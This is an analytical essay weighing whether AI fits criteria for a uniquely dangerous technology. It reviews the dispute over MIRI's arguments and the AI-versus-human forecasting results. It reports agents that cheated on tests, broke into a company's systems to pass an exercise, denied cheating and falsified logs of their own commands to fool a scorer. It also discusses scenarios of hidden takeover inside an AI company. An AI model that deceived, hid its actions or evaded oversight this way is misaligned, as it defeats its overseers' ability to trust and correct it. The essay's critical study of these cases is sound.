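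Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8 per cent of runs, so the rate can differ greatly between models from one company. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that deception is an engineering problem, since some developers have evidently made much more progress on it than others. But a low rate is less reassuring when a company runs many agents at once. If 250 agents each independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one would cheat would be about 87 per cent ($1 - 0.992^{250}$).

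One agent's cheating can also encourage others, so their chances of cheating may not be independent. On 11 July, after an agent confirmed that a first way into Hugging Face worked, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20 per cent to nearly all. Agents with many different exercises had already worked together on cheats that would help everyone. Many had begun trying to cheat before they found the board, so we can't tell from the July records how many would have behaved well if left alone. But Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Tests of single agents may therefore miss much of the risk. People also copy cheating colleagues, as Hanson would probably point out, so this isn't unique to AI.

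*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such tests are a warning about more serious settings. The July attack gives this some support, since it grew out of projects for cheating on an exercise. But breaking into a company to pass a test is still very different from having a lasting purpose beyond the test.

Some agents also hide their cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit to cheating when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes another British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares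 and Sabien, 2026) cites an incident with Anthropic's agents that involved manipulating people as well as computers.

Many of the July agents went further and worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious trials. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and they discussed the falsification openly in written reasoning that a person could also read. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the worst cases, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description.

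Amodei wrote in April 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in truly real-world settings. It is now wrong to say that AI systems do not deceive. No one has refuted the objection that they do not conceal lasting aims from their makers, but it is hard to be confident in it, because a system that concealed such aims well would look much like one that concealed none.

### Acceleration

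The weak reading of acceleration is nothing new, since engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and machine tools to make better machine tools for much longer. On the strong reading, AI would improve AI faster than people could follow. AI already speeds up some of the work. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that in 2025 agents became able to automate programming tasks that take hours. Wijk and colleagues could not have studied the break-in in the six days they had without AI to read the transcripts, so AI is also helping with research on AI. But speeding up part of a project speeds up the whole much less. If AI did a quarter of a laboratory's research instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only a third faster ($1/0.75$). People also still chose the tasks and judged the results in both the programming and the transcript reading, so neither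 example meets the strong reading.

### Opacity and unforeseen abilities

Doctors have used many treatments without understanding how they work. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but pharmacologists did not work out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still argue about how they cause unconsciousness. Yudkowsky and Soares are enthusiastic about pharmaceuticals, so they cannot consistently object to AI only because its makers can't explain it.

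Researchers understand parts of what happens inside a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how one of Anthropic's models added 36 and 59. Some pathways estimated the size of the sum while others worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The tracing method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. A model's account of its own reasoning can therefore be wrong, and researchers can check it against the model's internal workings only some of the time.

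Written reasoning was still very useful in July, since without it the investigators could hardly have learned that the agents were targeting the scorer. But some agents thought that Hugging Face's computers might be running their exercises, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Their investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

The strong reading of opacity is that makers can't foresee dangerous abilities. Drug makers also have a poor record of foreseeing harm. Companies sold thalidomide as a safe sedative from 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Governments responded by demanding better trials, which can show that a drug is safe even if nobody knows how it works. Trials work only partly for AI, because an agent, unlike a pill, may behave differently in a trial than in use.

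Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent example of an unexpected ability. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien write that Anthropic "stumbled upon" a capacity for hacking at the level of a nation state. In April 2026 the company released the model only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, while its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. People had expected AI to become good at hacking, so the surprise was mostly about timing, but the earlier arrival still gives organizations such as hospitals less time to update their software.

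Kapoor and Narayanan admit they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They attribute this to "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to be much better at some things than at others. Their mistake, despite careful thought about AI, supports the advocates' claim that abilities are hard to foresee. But it doesn't show that future surprises will be of a wholly new kind, like Thompson's car that turns itself into a fighter jet.

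### Unreliable agents

The agents in July were ingenious but also rather foolish, and spent days trying to get round a check that did not exist. The agents that analysed the transcripts for Wijk and colleagues were similarly mixed. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but their reports were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to catch some of these errors. They believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them.

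This is strong evidence that superintelligence had not arrived by the summer. It also weakens the argument from acceleration, because a model that often misses the key findings in a research project is not ready to run a laboratory. However, OpenAI has since released newer models.

Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that the gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably protects people from a sudden AI takeover, at least for now. He contrasts these agents with Waymo's driverless taxis, which spent years on easy roads until they were dependable. By June 2026 the taxis had driven over 270 million miles, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Companies have released language-model agents that can do many things but are not very dependable. Skorburg expects the gap to close eventually, and worries more about how people will reorganise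 their work around AI when it does.

Unreliability protects against some kinds of harm more than others. Suppose that each of 700 agents has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way into a company's computers. If the chances are independent, at least one will get in 99.9 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.99^{700}$), and it can tell the rest how, so most of the agents can fail without much effect on the attack. But if the 700 agents have to keep a plan secret for months, and each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the same calculation shows that the secret will get out 99.9 per cent of the time. Unreliable agents can therefore be dangerous at breaking into computers even if they are very unlikely to keep a long-term plan secret. That fits what happened in July, and it suggests that their unreliability is more reassuring about a patient, hidden takeover than about the next break-in.

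### Finality

Many failures are final in the weak sense that they can't be reversed, such as the release of cane toads in Australia or the extinction of a species. In the strong sense, a final AI failure would end humanity's chance to try again, as might a large enough nuclear war or engineered pandemic.

No incident that people survive and learn from can confirm the strong reading, because the survivors have another chance. The July break-in could not have refuted it either. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the case for expecting extinction made by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, concerns AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones. OpenAI was able to deactivate its prototype, but that system was much weaker, so this would be expected whether or not the institute is right about stronger AI.

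Indirect evidence could still change how likely finality seems. It would seem more likely if agents kept copies of themselves running that their developer could not find or remove, or if safeguards that worked on one generation of models regularly failed on the next. It would seem less likely if developers kept catching misbehaviour early, including any that agents were trying hard to hide.

Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, what the July agents did feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover through the AI company itself. She expects that within six months, leading agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside such a company. They could then bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed them more and more of its work. By the time they controlled the company's research, governments and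 armies might depend on its products.

"More than halfway" is a figure of speech, since nobody knows how far there is to go. Each step in her account also gives someone a chance to notice. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the same incident as support for what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents were still far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces when their behaviour became widely known, and the public reacted fiercely.

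Cotra replies that the agents were hardly trying to hide from people. They were focused on the scorer, and could easily have been more careful if they had been trying to fool human investigators. She is therefore unsure whether another warning as clear will come before it is too late. Her argument is stronger on this point, because catching agents that made little effort to hide is weak evidence that people would catch agents that tried harder. But Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the warning came and that people acted on it, which is more than some advocates had expected.

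*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies ideas from safety engineering to AI, treats loss of control more as an unfolding process or vicious circle than as a single decisive moment. If that is right, people would have many opportunities to recover, though they might not notice when the last one had passed. Whether the loss of control was final would then depend on how fast the process ran and how much people had come to rely on the systems they needed to switch off. Both can be studied in advance.

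The table sets each criterion beside some older examples and the evidence from 2026.

| Criterion | Weak reading and earlier examples | Strong reading | AI systems in 2026 | Does "it doesn't fit AI" still stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Acts unattended in unintended ways: Morris worm, cane toads | Pursues its own aims against the people in charge | Agents knowingly broke rules and attacked a company in order to pass a test | Only for aims unconnected with an assigned task |
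| Concealment | Behaves better in tests than in use: Volkswagen diesels | Hides a lasting aim from its makers | Agents cheat, deny it and falsify records, but with no clear case of a hidden lasting aim | Yes, on the strong reading |
| Acceleration | Helps to make better technology: machine tools, computers | Improves itself faster than people can follow | Agents automate hours of programming and speed up some research on AI, with people choosing the tasks and judging the results | Yes, on the strong reading |
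| Opacity | Works in ways its makers can't explain: aspirin, early alloys | Has dangerous abilities its makers can't foresee | Researchers understand models in part; skill at exploiting software flaws came about seven months ahead of trend | Partly |
| Finality | Does some harm that nobody can undo: cane toads | Ends humanity's chance to try again | People recovered from every known incident | Unsettled, since no survivable incident could confirm it |

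## Whether the criteria were chosen before or after the conclusion

A criterion may fit AI because somebody chose it for that purpose. Suppose a manager dislikes an applicant and then searches her CV for a reason to reject her. He finds that she has changed jobs three times in four years. That may even be a good reason, but he would have found something in almost any CV. Critics can suspect that advocates feared AI first and then searched its properties for reasons to justify the fear.

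### What the order can show

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing, when he pictured a snake with its tail in its mouth. Chemists accept the ring because it explains how benzene behaves, and its origin in a daydream doesn't count against it. Likewise, an AI system that hid its faults would be dangerous regardless of how people came to worry about it.

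The origin of a claim can affect how much support the evidence gives it. A theory predicts a fact if its author formed it without using that fact, and accommodates the fact if the author built the theory to fit it. John Maynard Keynes thought the difference didn't matter, while some philosophers have held that only predicted facts can support a theory. Most take a position in between. Rubin, who writes about scientific method, describes the debate as ongoing.

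Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference to overfitting. Suppose a scientist draws a curve through ten measurements. A polynomial with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through all of them, whatever they are, so a perfect fit is no sign that the curve is right. The curve also follows every measurement error and will probably miss the eleventh point badly. A straight line has only two adjustable numbers, so a close fit to all ten points is more impressive. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when the scientist does nothing to guard against overfitting.

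The philosopher Peter Lipton gave another explanation, which he called fudging. A scientist who already has the data knows what result her theory has to give, and she may bend the theory or its supporting assumptions to produce it. She can't do this for an experiment that nobody has run. On Lipton's account, her having the data first is only indirect evidence of fudging. Someone who can inspect the theory and see that she didn't bend it has little reason to care whether the data or the theory came first.

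Mathematicians often believe a theorem before they can prove it, and this doesn't count against the proof, because any competent reader can check the steps. The arguments about AI are harder to check, because it takes judgement to decide whether opacity matters more than, say, the ability to self-replicate, and that leaves room for fudging. Whether the criteria came before the conclusion therefore matters most to people who can't assess the arguments themselves and have to rely on the advocates.

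Suppose that one technology in fifty threatens humanity, and that a criterion chosen long ago fits 80 per cent of the threatening ones and 10 per cent of the others. If a new technology fits the criterion, the chance that it is a threat rises from 2 to 14 per cent. Now suppose that an advocate looks for a criterion after reaching a conclusion, and can find a plausible one for every threatening technology and for 95 per cent of the harmless ones. Finding one raises the chance only from 2 to 2.1 per cent.

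This also explains why people care who said what first. *State of the field*, a survey of why novel prediction matters, discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted results she had already gathered. Most people feel she has cheated. A natural explanation is that a real prediction would have given her theory more support.

### How easily a technology can be unique

Suppose somebody describes 100 technologies by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether each one can copy itself. Every other technology has an even chance of giving the same answer as AI on each feature, and the answers are independent. The chance that a particular technology matches AI on all ten is one in 1,024, so the chance that none of the other 99 does is

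$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{10}}\right)^{99} \approx 0.91$$

The ten features would single out any one of the 100 technologies, whether AI or the bicycle, about 91 per cent of the time, so on average about 91 of them would be unique in this sense.

Five features fixed in advance make a much harder test, which AI would pass only about 4 per cent of the time ($(31/32)^{99}$). But an advocate who could pick any five from a list of thirty would have 142,506 combinations to choose from, and on average about 6,100 of them would single out AI. If he chose after deciding that AI was special, he would almost certainly find one that did.

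Real features are not coin tosses, and an advocate can use only those that bear on the harm feared. If only six of the thirty features did, he would have six ways to choose five instead of 142,506. Requiring relevance therefore protects strongly against cherry-picking, much as preferring simple curves protects against overfitting. The protection is weaker if he also decides what counts as relevant after seeing which features AI has. It helps to know when people first proposed each criterion and what they thought of AI at the time.

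### The history of the criteria

Good set out the argument from acceleration in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which he had first drafted by April 1963, according to a note quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and adds only as a proviso that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to control it. In 1998 he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", but he can't have chosen the argument in 1965 to justify a fear he didn't yet have.

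The worry about agency is slightly older. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* about machines that people cannot effectively interfere with once they have started them, and said we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into such a machine is the one we really want. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, went further in a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, writing that Good's machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that anyone could keep such a machine locked up, because a mind that thought much faster than its keepers could give them "helpful advice" that would eventually set it free. Buterin's question about whether AI is a tool or an alternative to man is therefore at least thirty years old.

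Alan Turing noticed opacity before either of them. In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often know little about what was going on inside it. He presented this as one of the ways teaching such a machine would differ from ordinary programming, not as a danger.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed a different criterion in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He feared robots, engineered organisms and nanobots because all three could self-replicate. A bomb blows up only once, he wrote, but one bot can become many. Joy applied his criterion fairly, proposing that people give up the most dangerous research in all three fields, but it did not single out AI.

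Few of today's advocates base their case on self-replication, and Yudkowsky and Soares are enthusiastic about two of the three fields that Joy wanted to restrict. If they had dropped his criterion to protect those fields, they would be engaging in special pleading. They can answer that replication alone is a poor guide to danger, since yeast also replicates, and that copying matters for AI because the copies can plan. This answer is reasonable, but it shows that the list of criteria could have been different.

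Bostrom stated the finality criterion in general terms in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He defined these as threats to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its potential, and argued that people can't deal with them by trial and error because they would have no chance to learn from the error. Writers on nuclear war had made similar points before him. When he ranked the ways humanity might suddenly become extinct, he put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, below the possibility that we live in a simulation that somebody shuts down. Given that ranking, he is unlikely to have chosen the criterion to make AI stand out.

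The best-known description of an AI concealing its intentions came later, in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win. By then he already thought superintelligence was extremely dangerous, so he could have had a motive to look for reasons. But the leading AI systems of 2014 recognised images and played video games, so he could not have got the idea from seeing one of them deceive its makers.

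Two later works treated AI as one danger among several. In 2019 Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example, which did not involve AI, was a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He accepted the unwelcome implication that preventing disaster in such a world might require extreme surveillance. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in ten from misaligned AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics, and about one in a thousand each from nuclear war and climate change. He judged every cause by the same standard, and his estimate for AI was three times the next highest. But his numbers are personal estimates, so they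 could be fudged even if the standard is fair.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence as quickly as possible. He believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was truly right and do it. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), originally to build such a mind.

He described what changed his view in a series of autobiographical posts in 2008. At first he thought it unlikely that a superintelligence might not discover any objective morality, but felt he ought to plan for the possibility. Over the next few years he took it increasingly seriously. In one post, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he explains that he came to see a powerful mind as a process that steers the world towards some target, which need not be a kind one. By then he accepted the premise about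 intelligence and motives that he shares with Pinker.

This history counts against the suspicion that Yudkowsky feared AI before he had reasons to. He reached a conclusion that made his own plans look reckless, and people rarely bias their reasoning toward conclusions like that. He wrote this account himself some years later, but his early enthusiasm is on record. The history is much weaker evidence about the reasons he has added since. By the mid-2000s his reputation and his institute depended on the danger being real, so he had as much motive to protect his new conclusion as he once had to protect the old one.

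### Arguments that changed

Other advocates have changed their arguments and kept working on the same problem. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Tom Adamczewski (2019) compared the case in *Superintelligence* with the arguments that became prominent after it. He found that the book combined a focus on misalignment, an assumption that AI would probably become superintelligent in a sudden leap, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe was likely.

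The book's case depended on the leap. It explained how a single AI could become strong enough to defeat everyone else, why people could not solve the problem by trial and error, and why a treacherous turn was likely. On the last point, a commenter on Adamczewski's summary argued that if AI improves gradually, people should first meet weaker systems that try to deceive them and fail.

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, who both study AI risk, still focused on misalignment but did not rely on the leap. They argued that businesses might gradually hand the economy over to misaligned systems until human values had little influence. Others raised dangers unrelated to misalignment, such as misuse, war between great powers, and competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski thought that these newer arguments were generally less detailed and that the dangers unrelated to misalignment were rarely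 existential in scale. He asked people who prioritized AI to say which arguments actually motivated them.

The belief that AI deserves priority seems to have outlasted the original arguments for it, though many of the newer arguments predict something short of extinction. Some of the change may also reflect who was speaking. One reader suggested that people who had always worried about misuse were now counted as part of the group. Another thought that many who talked about a leap had never considered it likely, but believed even a modest chance was worth preparing for.

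Making a new argument does not refute an old one. But it is suspicious when someone gives up an argument and remains as confident as before. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent, and the argument from a sudden leap had multiplied her odds by five. If she abandons that argument, her estimate should fall to about 17 per cent. To stay at 50 per cent, she needs another argument of equal strength, and it is fair to ask whether she already had one or went looking for it afterwards.

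The commenter who explained the treacherous turn also said it isn't clear why misuse, war or competition are reasons to worry about AI in particular, "as opposed to any important technology". An advocate who gives up the leap and relies on these reasons instead may therefore end up with criteria that are too broad, which is Hanson's complaint.

People in the field have often examined these arguments themselves. Adamczewski did his work at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview in which Garfinkel, who co-wrote the spoof about supersized machines, goes through Bostrom's case and asks what smoother progress would imply for it. MIRI's researchers have kept the original conclusion (Bensinger et al., 2025).

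### Whether GPT-4 counted against the older arguments

The most detailed dispute about who had argued what began with Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Barnett, who studies AI progress, maintained that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger had once thought two things would be hard:

1. Writing down a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does.
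2. Getting an AI to care about maximising that function.

OpenAI's GPT-4 could already answer ethical questions sensibly and usually followed instructions as people meant them. Barnett thought GPT-4 was on the way to solving the first problem, because people could ask such a model how good or bad an outcome was. He concluded that MIRI's researchers should now think alignment is somewhat easier than they had thought before, but he did not claim that it was easy or that GPT-4 cared about human values.

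Barnett supported his history with quotations. In one essay, Yudkowsky imagined a man who wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building and gets a result he didn't want, because the wish left out nearly everything he cared about. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this pretty realistic for a fictional portrayal of AI. Barnett also quoted an unsigned reference page, which he took to be Yudkowsky's, stating that as of 2017 no proposed formal way of capturing human values had survived criticism.

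Yudkowsky replied beneath Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said he had always distinguished between getting something into an AI's predictions and getting it into its preferences, and that only the second was hard. He argued that the complexity of human values mattered because it made the second task harder. He compared GPT-4's grasp of ethics to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which are a real improvement but no reason to expect the machine to work. He also admitted that he and his colleagues had not expected GPT-4, and so had not worded their old explanations to prevent this misunderstanding.

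Barnett replied that Yudkowsky was refuting a claim Barnett hadn't made. Barnett had explicitly denied that MIRI expected AI to be unable to understand people. He argued that a model that openly gives its judgements when asked is more useful than one that merely has the knowledge inside it.

Soares had better evidence of what he used to think. In the abstract of his earlier paper on the problem, he had written that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He also recalled a conversation in late 2021 or early 2022 with people from OpenAI or perhaps Anthropic, who suggested testing whether language models had trouble with ethical questions. He said he had predicted that the models would find these no harder than other questions. If he remembered correctly, he expected answers like GPT-4's. But this was a private remark that he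 recalled after the event, and GPT-3 had already been answering questions for more than a year when he made it.

He also disputed Barnett's first problem. He argued that answering dilemmas as well as an ordinary person is very different from knowing which futures are worth pursuing with enormous power. He thought that choosing the right target was less than a fifth of the difficulty, and that most of it was making an AI pursue any chosen target.

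Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one by one. In the fable from Yudkowsky's 2016 talk, for instance, the AI talks with its programmers in English, so the story can't be about a machine that doesn't understand them. He also explained why beliefs should be easier to get right than preferences. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will make mistakes that its training can correct, but an AI that doesn't value human welfare can be just as good at chemistry. And he asked what Barnett's function was for, since developers could always have asked a human which outcomes were good. Bensinger also conceded that the cauldron might be a poor example, that MIRI's terminology had been confusing, and that parts of an essay he had written before joining the institute seemed false or unclear.

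One reader thought the dispute should have been about timing. Yudkowsky may always have expected a superintelligence to understand people, but he seemed to expect this understanding to arrive just before superintelligence or with it, and it came years earlier. Barnett quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitting that neither of them had predicted such language ability so soon, and that this changed some of their views about AI. Bensinger doubted that early understanding helped much with alignment. The reader suggested that developers could make systems write out their reasoning in words people can read. Such reasoning helped the investigators of the July 2026 break-in, though it didn't prevent the attack.

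The documents partly support both sides. The distinction between understanding and caring was in print years before GPT-4, so MIRI's researchers did not invent it to explain GPT-4 away. But Barnett is right that they also treated writing down human values as a serious problem, and illustrated it with stories in which a badly worded request causes disaster. Old texts can show that someone made a claim, but they seldom show how much weight the person gave it, which is easy to misremember later.

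Even on MIRI's account, people should have changed their view somewhat, though the change could be small. Suppose that in 2015 somebody saw a 50 per cent chance of solving the first problem and a 20 per cent chance of solving the second, and so a 10 per cent chance of solving both. If GPT-4 had completely solved the first, the chance of solving both would double to 20 per cent, but the chance of failure would fall only from 90 to 80 per cent.

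Another reader asked how anyone could tell that a model was only predicting human preferences and didn't share them. This is the most serious worry about accommodation in the dispute, because if no behaviour could count as evidence that a model cares, the claim that it doesn't care will fit every well-behaved model. One of MIRI's defenders imagined a machine that predicts text by simulating the physics of the whole universe. It would answer moral questions as well as GPT-4 does without containing anything like concern for people, so the answers alone are very weak evidence that a model cares. He thought that evidence from inside a model would be more relevant. A different commenter said he would change his mind if he saw a language model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules, even without extra filters. Tests of this kind keep the argument from fitting every possible result, provided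 people agree on them beforehand.

### Sorting the criteria

The table sorts the five criteria by when people stated them and what has happened to them since.

| Criterion | Early statement | Later history | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Good, 1965 | Much the same argument | Stated before the evidence |
| Agency | Wiener, 1960; Vinge, 1993 | Same worry, with less stress on badly worded goals and more on what training produces | Stated before the evidence, partly revised |
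| Concealment | Bostrom, 2014 | Some advocates now expect failed attempts first | Stated before the evidence, partly revised |
| Finality | Bostrom, 2002 | Some advocates no longer rely on a sudden leap | Revised |
| Opacity | Turing, 1950, but not as a danger | Became a main reason for fear once large neural networks were in use | Added later |

Acceleration, agency and concealment are the hardest criteria to dismiss as rationalisations, because people stated them long before anyone had built the systems they are now applied to. The July break-in fits the thesis of instrumental convergence, which Omohundro had set out in an early form by 2008, and an advocate can count this as a successful prediction. But the prediction was vague, with no date and no estimate of how often such things would happen, and a forecast that some AI will one day misbehave is hard to get wrong. The acceleration criterion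 is too old to have been tailored to today's AI, but AI does not yet meet the strong reading of it.

The evidence about concealment so far fits the gradual version better than Bostrom's original, in which the AI behaves well until it can win. The July agents made crude and obvious attempts to falsify their records, as one would expect if weaker systems try to deceive people and fail. Advocates who held the gradual view in 2019 can count this as a successful prediction. Those who held the 2014 view can reply, perhaps correctly, that the dangerous systems are still to come, but they did not predict what the July agents did.

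Finality involves both a general rule and a claim about AI. Bostrom's rule that nobody can learn from extinction by trial and error is as sound as it was in 2002, and he did not single out AI when he stated it. The reason for thinking that AI would cause such a failure has changed. A sudden leap would explain why there could be only one try. Advocates who expect gradual change have to explain why people would not correct their mistakes along the way. One commenter on Adamczewski's summary suggested that accidents could get worse for decades while countries quarrel over what to do, and some of them speed up their research in the hope that better systems will help. That could happen, but it is a different argument from Bostrom's, and the earlier arguments for a sudden leap do not support it.

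The evidence that a criterion was chosen in advance is weakest for opacity. In the 2000s, MIRI's researchers often pictured programmers writing an AI's goals themselves, with the danger being that they would write the wrong ones. When Amodei complained that nobody understands trained models, those models already existed. Nobody disputes that they are opaque, and the late date of the complaint doesn't change that. But advocates can't claim AI's opacity as a success for their theory, and they still have to show why it makes AI more dangerous than the metallurgists' alloys.

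Critics can also fit awkward facts to their view. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute AI's rapid progress at hacking to "jaggedness" and the July break-in to poor security. They may be right, but they gave both explanations after the events. If every surprising advance is attributed to jaggedness and every escape to poor security, neither can count as evidence against the view that AI is normal technology.

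## Predictions each side has committed to

People who explain events afterwards are easier to trust if they have also made predictions that could turn out wrong. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

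Both predictions follow from their view that few important tasks are like chess, where a computer's speed is decisive. They think much of the uncertainty about an election is irreducible error, meaning that it comes from chance and no forecaster could remove it, and that skilled people already forecast nearly as well as possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor qualified this by saying that the humans should be trained, would do best in teams, and may use simple automated tools. They were also unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as a persuader running out of patience or a forecaster saying 90 per cent about events that happen 80 per cent of the time.

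### AI against expert forecasters

The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments that come close to a fair test. A team of ten professional forecasters competes with the ten best bots, programs that use language models to research a question and estimate probabilities. Metaculus reports that in the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions and the professionals answered 99 of them. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts and gave the bots a head-to-head score, where zero means the teams did equally well. The table also includes the summer results from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

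| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94 per cent of the time. Individual professionals still do well, but their lead is shrinking. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

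Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, since the bots have caught up with the professionals but not overtaken them. The contest fits the conditions they attached to the prediction fairly well. In the 2025 tournament, according to Metaculus, the professionals could see one another's forecasts and discuss them, as a team would. But many of the questions aren't geopolitical, such as one about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. In the spring, the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no ones, though the samples were small.

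The Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar result in July 2026 from ForecastBench, its benchmark comparing AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at prediction. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms.

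Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also suspects that the AI systems copy market prices, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 entrants up to August had demonstrably beaten those prices. The superforecasters hadn't either, so an AI could roughly match the superforecasters on these questions just by copying the prices. Good Judgment is right that a comparison with individuals' forecasts from 2024 is a poor test of a prediction about teams, and the Metaculus tournaments are better evidence.

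Even so, the bots improved faster than some experts expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the election forecaster Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while Tyler Cowen thought it would need one or two. Cowen's guess now looks much better. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, changed his mind within a year. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but by August 2026 he thought they were close. A bot was then leading the summer Metaculus Cup, an open contest between people and bots. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the leaderboard doesn't depend on his opinion.

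### How large a lead would count

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, has accepted the forecasting prediction as a test. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), he says he has never found a decisive refutation of it. If AI matches the best humans and then plateaus, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least for the near term. If it far surpasses them, he thinks people should worry that it will do the same in other skills. He expects to have a good idea of the outcome within a year and a decisive answer within two. Advocates in this dispute rarely accept a critic's test and say when it should be settled.

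In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander gives AI about a 70 per cent chance of going far beyond the best human forecasters. He is answering Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sport and 6 per cent on box-office takings. Reeves suggests that most of the remaining uncertainty is chance. Alexander replies that sport is a special case, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. On Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, professionals already improve on guesswork about three times as much as the markets did on sport.

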